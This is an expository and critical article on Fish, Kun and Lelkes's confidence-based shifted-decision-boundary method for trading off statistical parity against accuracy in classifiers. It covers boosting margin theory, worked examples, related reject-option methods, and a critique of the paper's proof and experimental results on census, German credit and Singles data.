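# Fish, Kun and Lelkes's Confidence-Based Method for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy

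## The problem the paper addresses and Kun's blog posts behind it

Benjamin Fish, Jeremy Kun and Ádám D. Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, proposed a way to make a trained classifier give two groups of people favourable decisions at the same rate while losing little accuracy. They were doctoral students in mathematics at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They posted the paper on arXiv in January 2016, and it appeared that May in the proceedings of the SIAM International Conference on Data Mining in Miami. Their method, the shifted decision boundary (SDB), lowers the score that members of one group need for a favourable decision, so the decisions that change are those the classifier was least sure about. They also warn that some plainly unreasonable methods do well on the two usual measures, accuracy and equal rates, and they propose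 a further test to expose them.

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, here +1 for the favourable outcome (a loan, say) and −1 for the unfavourable one. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training data, a set of past cases with a label attached to each. The problem arises when those labels reflect past discrimination. If a bank's officers turned down creditworthy women for years, a classifier that learns to imitate the officers will turn down such women too, even though nobody programmed it to. Deleting the column for sex or race does not fix this, because other columns correlate with it. Kun pointed out in a July 2015 blog post that an algorithm can learn race from data with no explicit racial features.

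The protected group, S, is the group to shield from discrimination, and everyone else makes up the complement of S. For a classifier h, Fish and colleagues define the bias as

bias(h) = Pr[h(x) = 1 | x not in S] − Pr[h(x) = 1 | x in S]

or, in words, the share of the complement that gets the positive label minus the share of the protected group that gets it. A positive bias means that the classifier favours the complement. Statistical parity, which other authors call demographic parity, means a bias of zero, or within a small tolerance of zero. The same formula applies to the labels in a dataset. The paper's main example is the Census Income dataset, which describes 48,842 American adults from the 1994 census and labels each by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Of the 32,650 men, 30.38% did. Of the 16,192 women, 10.93% did, so the bias of the labels is 19.45 percentage points.

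Fish and colleagues assume that all of that gap is unjustified. They acknowledge that some people explain part of the pay gap by men's longer average working hours, and they point to earlier research on "explainable" discrimination, but they set the possibility aside. They do not test this strong assumption, although the census data record each person's weekly hours. The approach depends heavily on it, because removing all 19.45 points would overcorrect if part of the gap had an innocent cause.

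Biased labels also distort the measurement of accuracy, because researchers can only count errors against the labels they have. A classifier that matched every census label would reproduce the 19.45-point gap exactly, so the decisions of a classifier with parity have to differ from some labels. Bringing a perfect classifier to parity with the fewest changes means raising the women's rate to the men's. This takes about 3,150 changed decisions, or 6.4% of everyone in the dataset, and every one counts as an error. Real classifiers already make more errors than that, so this figure doesn't determine how much accuracy they would lose by reaching parity. The loss depends on whose decisions change, since accepting a woman whom the classifier had wrongly rejected corrects an error instead of adding one.

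### AdaBoost, signed confidence and margin

Fish, Kun and Lelkes choose whose decisions to change using the classifier's confidence, an idea from the theory of boosting. Kun explained that theory in two 2015 posts on the blog *Math ∩ Programming*, written while the research was under way.

Boosting combines many crude rules into one accurate classifier. Its standard form is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire devised. In *Weak Learning, Boosting, and the AdaBoost algorithm*, from 18 May 2015, Kun used decision stumps as the crude rules. A stump tests a single feature, such as whether a person is at least 30 years old, and outputs +1 or −1. All training examples start with equal weight. In each round the program draws 500 examples according to their weights and finds the stump that makes the fewest mistakes on them. It then raises the weight of the examples the stump got wrong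 and lowers the weight of the rest, so that the hard cases are more likely to be drawn in later rounds. A stump with weighted error ε gets a vote of size α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), and the sign of the total vote is the final decision.

The May post includes early work towards the later paper. Kun wrote the code with Lelkes and Fish and ran it on the census data for 20 rounds, which gave an error of 15.3% on the training data and 15.2% on the test data. The first stump had a weighted error of 0.199, so its vote had a weight of about 0.70. By the last round, the best stump was wrong 47% of the time on the reweighted data, hardly better than chance, and the weight of its vote had shrunk to about 0.05. Kun reported that running 100 rounds did not help much. The 2016 experiments also use stumps and 20 rounds. The code lets the user choose what quantity the stumps minimise, and one of the paper's baselines,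 fair weak learning (FWL), needs this option because it boosts stumps that minimise the sum of error and bias.

A weighted vote gives more than a decision, because it can be close or lopsided. Fish and colleagues define the signed confidence for a person x, after T rounds, as

conf(x) = (α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x)) / (α₁ + … + α_T)

where h₁ to h_T are the stumps and α₁ to α_T their votes. With positive votes the result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose three stumps hold 55%, 25% and 20% of the vote, and the first says −1 while the others say +1. The signed confidence is −0.10, a narrow rejection. Had all three said −1 it would have been −1. The margin is the signed confidence multiplied by the label in the data, so it is positive when the decision matches the label. If the person in the example has the label +1, the margin is −0.10 and the classifier has made an error, though not a confident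 one. Signed confidence needs no label, which is why the method can use it on new people.

Margins owe their standing to a puzzle about boosting. Researchers had noticed that AdaBoost often kept improving on new data after it had stopped making any mistakes on its training data, at a stage when an ever longer vote should have begun to fit noise. Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee offered an explanation in 1998, and Kun worked through their proof in *The Boosting Margin, or Why Boosting Doesn't Overfit*, from 21 September 2015. Their theorem holds with high probability over the choice of training data, and for every threshold θ above zero:

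error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + a term of order √(log m · log|H| / (m θ²))

Here m is the number of training examples and |H| is the number of possible stumps. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound, so adding rounds does not loosen it by itself, and it helps if it widens the margins.

The proof replaces the long weighted vote with a short unweighted one, which averages the answers of N stumps drawn at random, each with a probability equal to its share of the vote. On average the short vote equals the long one, and the chance that it differs by more than θ/2 in a given direction is at most e^(−Nθ²/8). There are at most |H|^N possible short votes, few enough for one training sample to give a fair estimate of all their errors at once. A suitable choice of N balances the error from shortening the vote against the error from estimating on a sample.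 As Kun remarked, the theorem is about voting schemes in general, not just AdaBoost.

The September post does not mention fairness, but the paper's guarantee for SDB is a corollary of this theorem. The theorem bounds the error rate over a whole population, but it does not establish that someone rejected by a narrow margin is more likely to have been misjudged than someone rejected by a wide one. Fish and colleagues write only that the theory "suggests" this, and they rely on the census data to support it.

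### Statistical parity and its limits

Kun's other two posts deal with the goal. *What does it mean for an algorithm to be fair?*, from 13 July 2015, argues that fairness has no accepted definition. American law has the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group. The "80% rule" puts a number on "disproportionately", but according to Kun nobody enforces the rule as stated, and decisions usually depend on whether one individual was treated unfairly. Kun wanted a definition that mathematicians could prove theorems about. In Kun's view, people who deploy an algorithm should have to show that it does not discriminate, but they had no agreed property to prove.

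Kun's post *One definition of algorithmic fairness: statistical parity*, from 19 October 2015, uses the example of a bank that lends less to people who dye their hair teal, although on average they are as creditworthy as anyone else. If 30% of other people get loans, parity requires that roughly 30% of teal-haired people get them too. Kun then computed the bias of the census labels against several groups. The bias against women is 0.1963, or 19.63 points, slightly above the paper's 19.45 because he used only the training part of the data. The bias against divorced people is 0.1582.

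In the post, Kun gives the example of a rule that predicts a high income for people of Indian origin and a low income for everyone else. Its gender bias is only 0.003, because it predicts a high income for just 0.3% of people. It also agrees with about three-quarters of the labels, since fewer than a quarter of the people in the dataset earn more than $50,000, though Kun guessed that its accuracy was probably very low. A useless rule can thus have almost no bias and an accuracy that looks respectable, which is close to the 2016 paper's criticism of the standard measures.

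Kun acknowledged that parity fixes how many people in each group get a loan, but not whether they are the right people. When the labels are untrustworthy, the data alone cannot settle that question, so somebody has to bring in knowledge of the domain. The mathematics also does not show that parity is the right target, since teal-haired people might really be worse credit risks. Kun's answer was that a society can decide to protect a group by law whatever the facts are, and the algorithm designer then takes parity as given. The paper instead assumes that the protected group is not really a worse risk.

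A bank that wants to discriminate can also satisfy parity and carry on. Here Kun drew on *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), in which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues list six such "evils", some of them compatible with parity, and retold two of them with the teal-haired borrowers:

- **Self-fulfilling prophecy.** The bank lends to teal-haired people who are obviously bad risks. When they default, it has a record to justify refusing teal-haired applicants in future.
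- **Reverse tokenism.** The bank turns down a few excellent applicants from the rest of the population. When a teal-haired applicant complains, it points to one of them and says that even she did not get a loan.

The first can happen without malice. If the bank picks its teal-haired borrowers at random and everyone else with care, the teal-haired borrowers will do worse on average, even though the lending rates match. This possibility matters most for the paper because its naive baseline, random relabeling (RR), does the same thing to a classifier's output by turning randomly chosen rejections in the protected group into acceptances. Dwork and colleagues proposed a different standard, that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. It requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, which is hard to find. Fish and colleagues stayed with parity partly because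 SDB doesn't need such a measure.

### From the workshop to the conference

Kun (2016), in *My Graduate Career in Math*, credits Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist then at the University of Utah, with pointing out the new field of fairness in machine learning, which Kun then took up with fellow graduate students. The July post mentions a talk two days earlier on changes to AdaBoost "that seem to make it more fair". The talk was part of a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The programme (ICML, 2015) lists it as "Fair Boosting: A Case Study", by Fish, Kun and Lelkes. Two other talks that afternoon, one by Zubin Jelveh and Michael Luca and one by Indrė Žliobaitė, also dealt with the relation between accuracy and fairness, so the trade-off was a shared concern in the field by then.

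The workshop paper, *Fair boosting* (2015), already proposed SDB but was narrower in scope. Its abstract describes only AdaBoost, tested only on the census data, with four variants compared against the unmodified algorithm. The 2016 paper also tests four variants of AdaBoost, probably the same ones. The "new notion of fairness" in the workshop abstract is probably an early form of the 2016 paper's extra test, resilience to random bias (RRB).

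For the conference, Fish, Kun and Lelkes added two more kinds of classifier: support vector machines, which separate the classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and logistic regression, which outputs a probability. They also added two datasets, one on German credit risks and one on the household incomes of single people. Their claim became more modest. In 2015 they wrote that the method "outperforms the state of the art" on the census data, and in 2016 that it "performs comparably to or outperforms" earlier algorithms.

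Kun promised in the July post to write about "some of the ideas I and my coauthors have worked on", and in the October post to write about individual fairness. Neither piece seems to have appeared. The blog's fairness tag holds only the July and October posts, and no later title or tag in Kun's full list of posts up to April 2026 mentions the subject. The closest post is a set of notes from August 2017 on mathematics and gerrymandering. By then Kun had left academic research. After the doctorate, Kun worked at a Bitcoin startup and then at Google, first on supply-chain planning for data centres and later, according to Kun's page, on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them.

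## How the method shifts the decision boundary

SDB starts from a classifier that somebody has already trained on the biased labels in the ordinary way. It needs only a signed confidence for each person. In Fish and colleagues' definition, the classifier with a shift of λ is

h_λ(x) = 1 if x is in S and conf(x) ≥ −λ

h_λ(x) = sign(conf(x)) otherwise

A member of S gets a favourable decision with any score down to −λ, while everyone else needs a positive score. Two applicants who both score −0.1 can therefore get different decisions, and the lender has to know which one belongs to S. The rule only adds acceptances, which fits the paper's assumption that S is the group with the lower rate.

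Given a tolerance ε, the algorithm chooses the shift λ with the fewest errors among those that bring the bias within ε of zero. The search is short because raising λ changes a decision only when the cut-off passes the score of another rejected member of S. A program can therefore sort those people by score and check them from highest to lowest. Each newly accepted person lowers the bias by 1/|S|, where |S| is the size of the group.

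SDB uses only the order of the scores within S. Sorting people by confidence is itself a ranking, which the classifier learned from the same biased labels. This weakens the contrast that Fish, Kun and Lelkes draw between SDB and earlier methods that assume a ranking of individuals or learn one from data. If past officers treated some women worse than others, the scores may reflect that, and SDB may then accept the wrong women first.

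Each kind of classifier needs its own version of the confidence:

- **AdaBoost.** The confidence is the normalised vote. A score of −0.2 means that 40% of the vote was in favour, so λ = 0.2 accepts members of S who have at least 40%.
- **Support vector machines.** The confidence is the distance from the surface that separates the classes, with a minus sign on the unfavourable side. Unlike the normalised vote, it can exceed 1, which does no harm because only the order counts.
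- **Logistic regression.** The paper uses the predicted probability p, which lies between 0 and 1. Inserted into the rule as it stands, this would accept everyone, because no probability is negative. The rule works with p − 1/2, and λ = 0.1 then lowers the required probability for S from 0.5 to 0.4.

SDB also needs confidence scores that differ from person to person. On the small German credit dataset, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries, gave almost everybody the same confidence. Fish and colleagues report that this made SDB useless, so they switched to a straight boundary for that dataset.

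### A worked example, with random relabeling for comparison

Suppose a classifier accepts five of ten people outside S. The ten people in S score 0.6, 0.2, −0.05, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.9. It accepts the two with positive scores, so the bias is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Suppose also that, according to the labels, the person at −0.05 is the only one it wrongly rejected. The table shows what happens as the cut-off is lowered.

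| λ | Accepted in S | Bias | Change in errors, out of 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | −0.1 | +2 |

With λ = 0.2, SDB accepts three more people and removes the bias. It corrects one error and makes two new ones, a net increase of one error among 20 people. The smallest shift improves accuracy. If the tolerance is ε = 0.1, the algorithm stops at λ = 0.1, where the number of errors is the same as at the start. The remaining bias is then 0.1, the most the tolerance allows, and is still against S. This will often happen, because later acceptances tend to add more errors than earlier ones.

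Random relabeling (RR) reaches the same acceptance rate without looking at the scores, by flipping every rejection in S with the same probability,

p = bias / (share of S that the classifier rejects)

which here is 0.3/0.8 = 3/8. On average it flips three of the eight rejections. It corrects the one wrong rejection with probability 3/8 and spoils each of the seven right ones with the same probability, so the expected net cost is 21/8 − 3/8 = 2.25 errors, against one for SDB. The person at −0.9 is as likely to benefit as the person at −0.05. RR also removes the bias only on average: in a group this small, it flips exactly three people in about 28% of runs. Fish and colleagues compare this kind of fix to closing a wage gap by giving raises to a random group of women. Random massaging (RM), their other naive baseline, makes the random flips in the training labels instead and then trains a classifier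 on them.

### Why narrow rejections should be cheap to reverse

The method beats RR in the example because the wrong rejection is close to the boundary. Suppose a rejected person has the label +1 with probability q. Rejecting that person is an error with probability q and accepting them is an error with probability 1 − q, so flipping the decision adds 1 − 2q errors on average. That is 0.1 errors when q = 0.45 and 0.9 when q = 0.05. Flips near the boundary therefore add few errors if q rises towards one half as the score rises towards zero.

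As evidence, Fish and colleagues show two histograms of AdaBoost's confidences on the census data, one for everybody and one for the people it misclassified. The errors cluster around zero, which fits the argument but does not prove it, since they would also cluster there if most people scored near zero. The relevant measure is the error rate at each score, which readers have to work out by comparing the two histograms. SDB also changes predictions only for women with negative scores, so its effect on accuracy depends on how many of the women just below the boundary actually earned more than $50,000.

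Another argument for the same flips is that they help the applicants who suffered the discrimination. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, describe a decision maker who scores each applicant on merit, then subtracts a fixed amount b for applicants in the disadvantaged group and adds b for the others. This adjustment changes outcomes only for applicants near the cut-off. If the decision maker only subtracts, and the classifier's score tracks the adjusted score, then SDB with λ = b undoes the harm exactly. On this account, some of SDB's "errors" correct unfair labels. The data cannot confirm this, however, because they do not include the merit scores.

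### The accuracy guarantee

Fish and colleagues back the intuition with a theorem that extends the margin bound from boosting theory. It applies to weighted votes such as AdaBoost's, so it does not cover their support vector machines or logistic regression. Pick a threshold θ above zero, and let A be the set of training examples that belong to S and score between −λ and −θ. These are the rejections that SDB reverses even though the classifier was fairly sure of them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

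Pr[y·h_λ(x) ≤ 0] ≤ P(A) · P(y·conf(x) ≥ −θ | A) + P(not A) · P(y·conf(x) ≤ θ | not A) + max(err(|A|), err(m − |A|))

The left side is SDB's error rate on new people, y is a person's label, and P stands for shares of the training examples. The parts on the right have these meanings:

- **Confident reversals.** P(A) · P(y·conf(x) ≥ −θ | A) is, apart from ties at exactly −θ, the share of training examples that lie in A and have the label −1. The classifier had rejected these people correctly and with some confidence, and SDB now accepts them.
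- **Narrow margins.** P(not A) · P(y·conf(x) ≤ θ | not A) is the share of examples outside A that the original vote got wrong or got right by no more than θ.
- **Estimation error.** The function err(n) allows for the difference between a sample of n examples and the whole population. It shrinks as n grows.

In the worked example with λ = 0.2 and θ = 0.1, A contains the people at −0.1 and −0.2, and each adds 1/20 to the bound. The person at −0.05 adds another 1/20 because their margin is narrow, even though SDB has corrected that error. The ordinary margin bound for the unshifted classifier already includes the people at −0.05 and −0.1, so the shift adds only the person at −0.2.

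The same holds in general. The margin bound counts everyone within θ of the boundary as a possible error, whichever way the decision goes, so reversing those decisions adds nothing to the bound. When λ is below θ, A is empty and the two shares reduce to the ordinary margin bound. As λ grows past θ, the bound rises with the share of S that scores between −λ and −θ and has the label −1. People in that range with the label +1 lower the bound, because SDB corrects confident mistakes about them.

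Fish and colleagues call the theorem a "strong theoretical justification" for SDB. Whether it guarantees anything in practice depends on the size of the estimation error, which, up to a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, is

err(n) = √( (d · log²(n/d)/θ² + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here d is the VC dimension of the stumps, the largest number of examples that stumps can label in every possible way. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, prove an exact formula for stumps on numerical features and cite an earlier one for yes/no features. Kun's program for the experiments, published under the username j2kun as *Code and experiments for "A confidence-based approach for balancing fairness and accuracy"* (2016), turns the census answers into 81 features and trains on data from 32,561 people. The formulas give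 d = 9 if all 81 features are numerical and d = 7 if all are yes/no.

With θ = 0.1, δ = 0.01, natural logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1, err(32,561) is about 1.09 for d = 5, 1.24 for d = 7 and 1.36 for d = 9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so under these assumptions the bound is trivially true. Reducing the term to 0.05 with d = 7 would take about 73 million training examples. The theorem also applies err to A alone, which loosens the bound further. If A contained 1,000 people, the term would be above 4.

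The looseness comes from the underlying theory. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) says that its bounds are "too loose to give practical quantitative predictions" and that AdaBoost did much better than they implied. It describes the VC-dimension version, which the 2016 theorem uses, as even looser. Assuming 1,000 possible stumps, the version for a finite set of stumps gives an error bound of roughly 66% for the census data, more than four times AdaBoost's actual error of about 15%.

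The proof also has gaps. In one sentence, Fish and colleagues condition on whether SDB flips the decision, note that −conf is also a weighted vote, and apply the theorem of Schapire and colleagues to each part. That theorem requires a random sample from a distribution that does not depend on the sample, but here the learned vote, which comes from the training examples, determines which people fall into which part. Fish and colleagues do not discuss this. A longer argument that covers every region a vote could define might repair the proof, but the error term would probably be larger. A smaller mistake is that when A is empty, err(0) involves a division by zero, so the reader has to drop that term to recover the ordinary bound.

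An ordinary test set gives a much stronger guarantee than the theorem. The census data include 16,281 people outside the training set. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the error rate measured on that many people is within 1.3 percentage points of the true rate with 99% probability, for any classifier fixed before testing. The theorem explains why small shifts should be harmless, but confidence in particular error rates has to come from the experiments.

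### Choosing the shift after training

Many fair learning methods fix the balance between bias and error before training, so trying another balance means training again. According to j2kun, one run of AdaBoost or a support vector machine takes about 5 to 30 minutes on the larger datasets, so trying twenty settings would take about 1 hour 40 minutes to 10 hours. With SDB, the programmer trains once, sorts the scores and reads off the bias and error for every possible λ.

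Fish and colleagues plot both quantities against the shift for each of their datasets. Someone setting a policy can see from these plots where reducing bias further starts to lower accuracy, as in the table above, and can adjust the tolerance later without changing the classifier. The example in the code uses logistic regression on the German credit data and prints a best shift of about −0.19. The minus sign is presumably there because the program stores the cut-off, −λ.

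For their reported results, Fish, Kun and Lelkes chose the λ that gave exact parity on the training data. Parity on new people then holds only approximately, and the theorem doesn't limit how far off it can be, because it bounds the error but not the bias. If the classifier overfits, its scores on the training data could also be misleading. Kamiran and colleagues recommend setting the equivalent parameter of their method on a separate validation set, which would also work for SDB. If the mix of applicants changes later, someone has to measure the bias again and reset λ.

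### Reject-option classification

Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang had published a very similar method, reject-option classification, in 2012. In decision theory, a classifier with a reject option does not label cases that are too uncertain. Reject-option classification labels those cases according to the person's group. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it accepts members of the disadvantaged group whose probability of a positive label is within some distance η of 1/2, and rejects everyone else in that range. It leaves the classifier's other decisions unchanged.

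SDB makes only half of this change, because it lowers the cut-off for S and leaves the cut-off for everyone else where it was. Suppose that the five accepted people outside S in the worked example score 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. With a band of 0.1 on either side of zero, the two-sided method accepts the people in S at −0.05 and −0.1 and rejects the person outside S at 0.05. Each group then has four acceptances, so the bias is again zero. Total acceptances rise from seven to eight, compared with ten under SDB. A bank with a fixed number of loans to give could not apply SDB without tightening its standards for everybody. The two-sided method keeps the bank closer to that number, but the bank has to refuse someone whom the classifier would have accepted.

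Kamiran and colleagues also translate the band into costs. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, the method treats a wrongful rejection in the disadvantaged group as 50% more costly than a wrongful acceptance. The same interpretation applies to SDB with logistic regression, where λ = 0.1 sets the cut-off for S at 0.4. The people who choose λ can then debate relative costs, which are more concrete than a distance on a confidence scale.

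Fish and colleagues do not cite the 2012 paper, although they cite three others that Kamiran co-authored. They describe their confidence-based analysis as new, to the best of their knowledge, for boosting, support vector machines and logistic regression. The link to margin theory does seem to be theirs, but the basic idea of using group membership to change a trained classifier's uncertain decisions had already been published. Kamiran and colleagues later cited Fish and colleagues' 2016 paper as using "a similar approach of shifting the decision boundary" to the one in their earlier work.

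Both methods depend on choosing the right size of change. Bantilan (2018), in *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, ran reject-option classification on the German credit data with the default band of themis-ml, an open-source fairness library. The gap between men and women went from 9.2 points in favour of men to 4.0 points in favour of women, so the band was too wide for parity. AIF360, another open-source toolkit, lets the user limit the remaining bias. Its *RejectOptionClassification* allows a bias between −0.05 and 0.05 by default, a limit that serves the same purpose as ε in SDB. The default search covers 100 classification thresholds and 50 band widths, whereas SDB searches for only one number.

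## What the experiments found and what they leave in doubt

Fish and colleagues tested SDB on three datasets. The largest is the Census Income data, with women as the protected group. In the German credit data, 1,000 people are labeled as good or bad credit risks. The protected group is people under 25, 59% of whom are labeled good risks, compared with 72% of older people. The third dataset, Singles, has 3,653 records of single people from a marketing survey. The task is to predict from 13 other attributes whether the household earns more than $25,000 a year, which 34% do. Gender is again the protected attribute, and the labels have a bias of 9.8 points.

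Fish, Kun and Lelkes trained AdaBoost, a support vector machine and logistic regression on each dataset. They compared the unmodified classifiers with versions that used SDB, random relabeling (RR) or random massaging (RM). For AdaBoost, they also tested a version with fair weak learning (FWL). All their figures are averages of ten runs. The figures for earlier methods come from the papers that introduced them, because Fish, Kun and Lelkes could not obtain the programs. Their own code, which j2kun published, reruns every experiment with one command and writes the results to text files.

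### The price of parity on the census data

| Method | Label error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, unmodified | 15.3% | 0.186 |
| AdaBoost with SDB | 18.2% | 0.001 |
| AdaBoost with RR | 20.8% | 0.009 |
| AdaBoost with RM | 18.6% | 0.038 |
| AdaBoost with FWL | 18.6% | 0.068 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 23.0% | 0.002 |
| Discrimination-aware decision trees | 16.0% | 0.009 |
| Rejecting everyone | 23.9% | 0 |

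The last row is calculated from the share of people in the dataset who earn more than $50,000, which is 23.9%, and is not one of the paper's results.

With AdaBoost, SDB removed almost all of the bias and raised error by 2.9 points, while RR raised it by 5.5 points. The increases were 3.2 and 6.0 points with logistic regression, and 4.0 and 5.4 with the support vector machine.

These figures also give a rough idea of how often SDB's changes were correct. To remove AdaBoost's bias, SDB has to accept about another 18% of the women, who make up a third of the dataset, so it changes about 6.1% of all decisions. Each change either corrects an error or adds one, so a net rise in error of 2.9 points means that corrections made up about 1.6 points and new errors about 4.5. About a quarter of the women SDB newly accepted therefore did earn more than $50,000, compared with around 5% under RR, which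 chooses at random. Most of SDB's changes still contradicted the labels, which suggests that even narrow rejections in these data were usually right by that measure.

RR nonetheless did well against published methods. Its error was 20.1% to 20.8%, depending on the learner, compared with 23.0% for Learning Fair Representations (LFR), a 2013 method that describes people in a way that hides their group. RR's bias was slightly higher, at 0.004 to 0.009 against 0.002, but the difference means little because the sampling error of the bias on a test set of 16,281 people is about 0.007. On the German data, RR with logistic regression beat a 2009 method called Classification with No Discrimination on both measures, with an error of 26.6% against 27.6% and a bias of 0.010 against 0.033. Fish and colleagues base their warning about the two usual measures on these results.

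Even rejecting everyone gives no bias and an error less than one percentage point above LFR's. The comparison is slightly unfair to LFR because LFR's test left out 3,620 incomplete records. Without those records, rejecting everyone gives an error of 24.8%, still only 1.8 points above LFR's.

RM works better than its random flips might suggest. With logistic regression its error was 18.1%, against 18.0% for SDB, though it left a bias of 0.026. To equalise the labels, RM has to flip 21.8% of the women's negative labels. If a woman with certain features had a probability q of a positive label before the flips, her probability afterwards is q + 0.218(1 − q), which exceeds one half whenever q exceeds 0.36. A classifier that estimated these probabilities correctly would therefore accept women with a q above 0.36. So random flips in the training labels can act much like a lower cut-off for women,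 which random flips in the finished decisions cannot do.

Massaging originally used a classifier's scores, rather than random selection, to choose whose labels to change. In *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) first train an ordinary classifier, then promote the highest-scoring women with negative labels and demote an equal number of the lowest-scoring men with positive ones. On the same census sample, their decision trees trained on data cleaned with methods of this kind had an error of 15.6% and a bias of 0.033. Fish and colleagues' RM with AdaBoost had a similar bias, but its error was three percentage points higher.

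The same three researchers developed the discrimination-aware decision trees in the table, which had an error about two points lower than SDB's. A decision tree sorts people into profiles, such as non-native people without a university degree, and gives everyone with the same profile the same decision. Leaf relabeling reverses the decision for whole profiles, starting with the one that removes the most bias for the accuracy lost. Unlike SDB, it can turn acceptances into rejections as well as rejections into acceptances. Kamiran and colleagues report an error of 14.0% and a bias of 0.167 for an ordinary tree, so reaching near-parity seems to have raised the trees' error by about two points.

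Fish and colleagues acknowledge the trees' lower error but discount it, writing that the trees' bias has a standard deviation of 0.015 across runs and that SDB's is "at least one order of magnitude smaller". But their table lists 0.007 to 0.011 for SDB, so the trees' standard deviation is only about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large. In the abstract of the conference version, they speak of "outperforming many of the prior algorithms", which is fair for the census data if the trees are excluded.

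### German credit and Singles

Fish and colleagues find the German results "puzzling" because SDB did not clearly beat the naive baselines and its label error barely changed as they shifted the boundary. The small number of young people in the data explains much of this. The percentages of good risks imply that only about one person in six is under 25. In the sample run that j2kun shows, the test error corresponds to 86 mistakes among 333 people, and a test set of that size would include roughly 54 young people. Logistic regression starts with a bias of 0.138, which SDB can remove by reversing seven or eight decisions. Even if all of those reversals were mistakes, the error would rise by only about two percentage points.

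With AdaBoost, RR had a lower error (24.3%) than SDB (27.5%) or the unmodified classifier (26.0%), although it left a bias of 0.038. Accepting everyone gives no bias and an error of 30.1%, not much worse than SDB's errors of 26.9%, 27.5% and 29.8%. The last figure is for the support vector machine, which makes one fewer error per 333 people than accepting everyone does. Fish and colleagues consider the dataset too small to support a significant conclusion.

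Singles is larger, but its table has a more serious problem, because its best result was probably copied from the German data by mistake. Fish and colleagues single out logistic regression with SDB as the best result on Singles, with an error of 0.2745, a bias of 0.0034 and a score of 0.8596 on their added test. AdaBoost with SDB has exactly the same three values on the German data. The standard deviations match as well, except that one is 0.640 in the Singles table and 0.064 in the German one, which looks like a slipped decimal point. Two learners on two datasets are very unlikely to agree to four decimal places on all three measures, and nothing else on Singles scores above 0.403 on the added test. Rerunning the public code should produce the right numbers, but the printed result should not count as evidence for SDB.

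The RR baseline also seems to have malfunctioned on Singles. By design it brings the expected bias to zero, yet the reported bias rose in all three cases:

| Learner | Bias, unmodified | Bias with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.055 | 0.146 |
| Logistic regression | 0.147 | 0.303 |
| AdaBoost | 0.097 | 0.212 |

Fish and colleagues do not comment on this. The bias at least doubled each time. Flipping rejections in the wrong group would roughly double it, so the program may have done that. Whatever the cause, beating RR on this dataset does not show that a method works well.

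That leaves SDB with two usable results on Singles. With the support vector machine, it cut the bias from 0.055 to 0.011 without raising the error, and RM did worse on both measures. With AdaBoost, SDB had an error of 29.9% and a bias of 0.014, while RM had 28.6% and 0.018. Most people would probably prefer RM in that case. FWL had the lowest error of the AdaBoost versions, 26.9%, but left a bias of 0.046.

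### Run-to-run variation

The very small biases in the tables are partly a product of averaging. AdaBoost with SDB has a bias of 0.0034 on the German data, with a standard deviation of 0.064. Fish and colleagues say they report biases without a sign. If they had dropped the sign in each run before averaging, the values from the ten runs would add up to 0.034, and their standard deviation could be at most about 0.011. So, unless the deviation is a misprint, they averaged the signed values first, and runs that favoured the young cancelled out runs that favoured the old. A typical run then missed parity by something like five points, rather than the third of a point in the table. The same check on the census data leads to the same conclusion, though a typical run there missed by only about half a point.

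Some of the other standard deviations on the German data are implausibly large, such as 0.566 for the bias of RM with logistic regression. The unmodified support vector machine has a standard deviation of zero, apart from rounding, for both error and bias on all three datasets. Fish and colleagues write that they split the data at random, but a new split for each run would have changed these results at least a little, so the ten runs of this classifier almost certainly used the same split. Those standard deviations therefore don't measure how the results would vary with other data.

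### Resilience to random bias

RR's good scores led Fish and colleagues to propose a further test. Nobody knows which of the census labels are unfair, so they add unfairness of a known kind and check whether a method can undo it. To measure resilience to random bias (RRB), a researcher takes these steps:

1. Toss a coin for each person and record the result as a new attribute. People with one of the two results form an artificial protected group, which has nothing to do with the labels.
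2. In that group, change each positive label to a negative one with probability η. The experiments use η = 0.2.
3. Train the algorithm on the altered labels.
4. Among the people in the group whose original label was positive, count the share whom the classifier accepts.

In symbols, for a learning algorithm A that produces the classifier h,

RRB_η(A) = Pr[h(x, b) = l(x) | b = 0, l(x) = 1]

where l(x) is the original label and b = 0 marks the artificial group. (The paper's definition lets b be −1 or 1 and then uses b = 0, a slip that does not change the idea.)

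| Dataset and learner | Unmodified | RR | SDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, AdaBoost | 0.437 | 0.466 | 0.546 |
| Census, logistic regression | 0.465 | 0.470 | 0.540 |
| Census, support vector machine | 0.270 | 0.282 or 0.293 | 0.317 |
| German, AdaBoost | 0.677 | 0.863 | 0.860 |
| German, logistic regression | 0.307 | 0.856 | 0.869 |
| German, support vector machine | 0.676 | 0.783 | 0.862 |
| Singles, AdaBoost | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
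| Singles, support vector machine | 0.242 | 0.259 | 0.306 |

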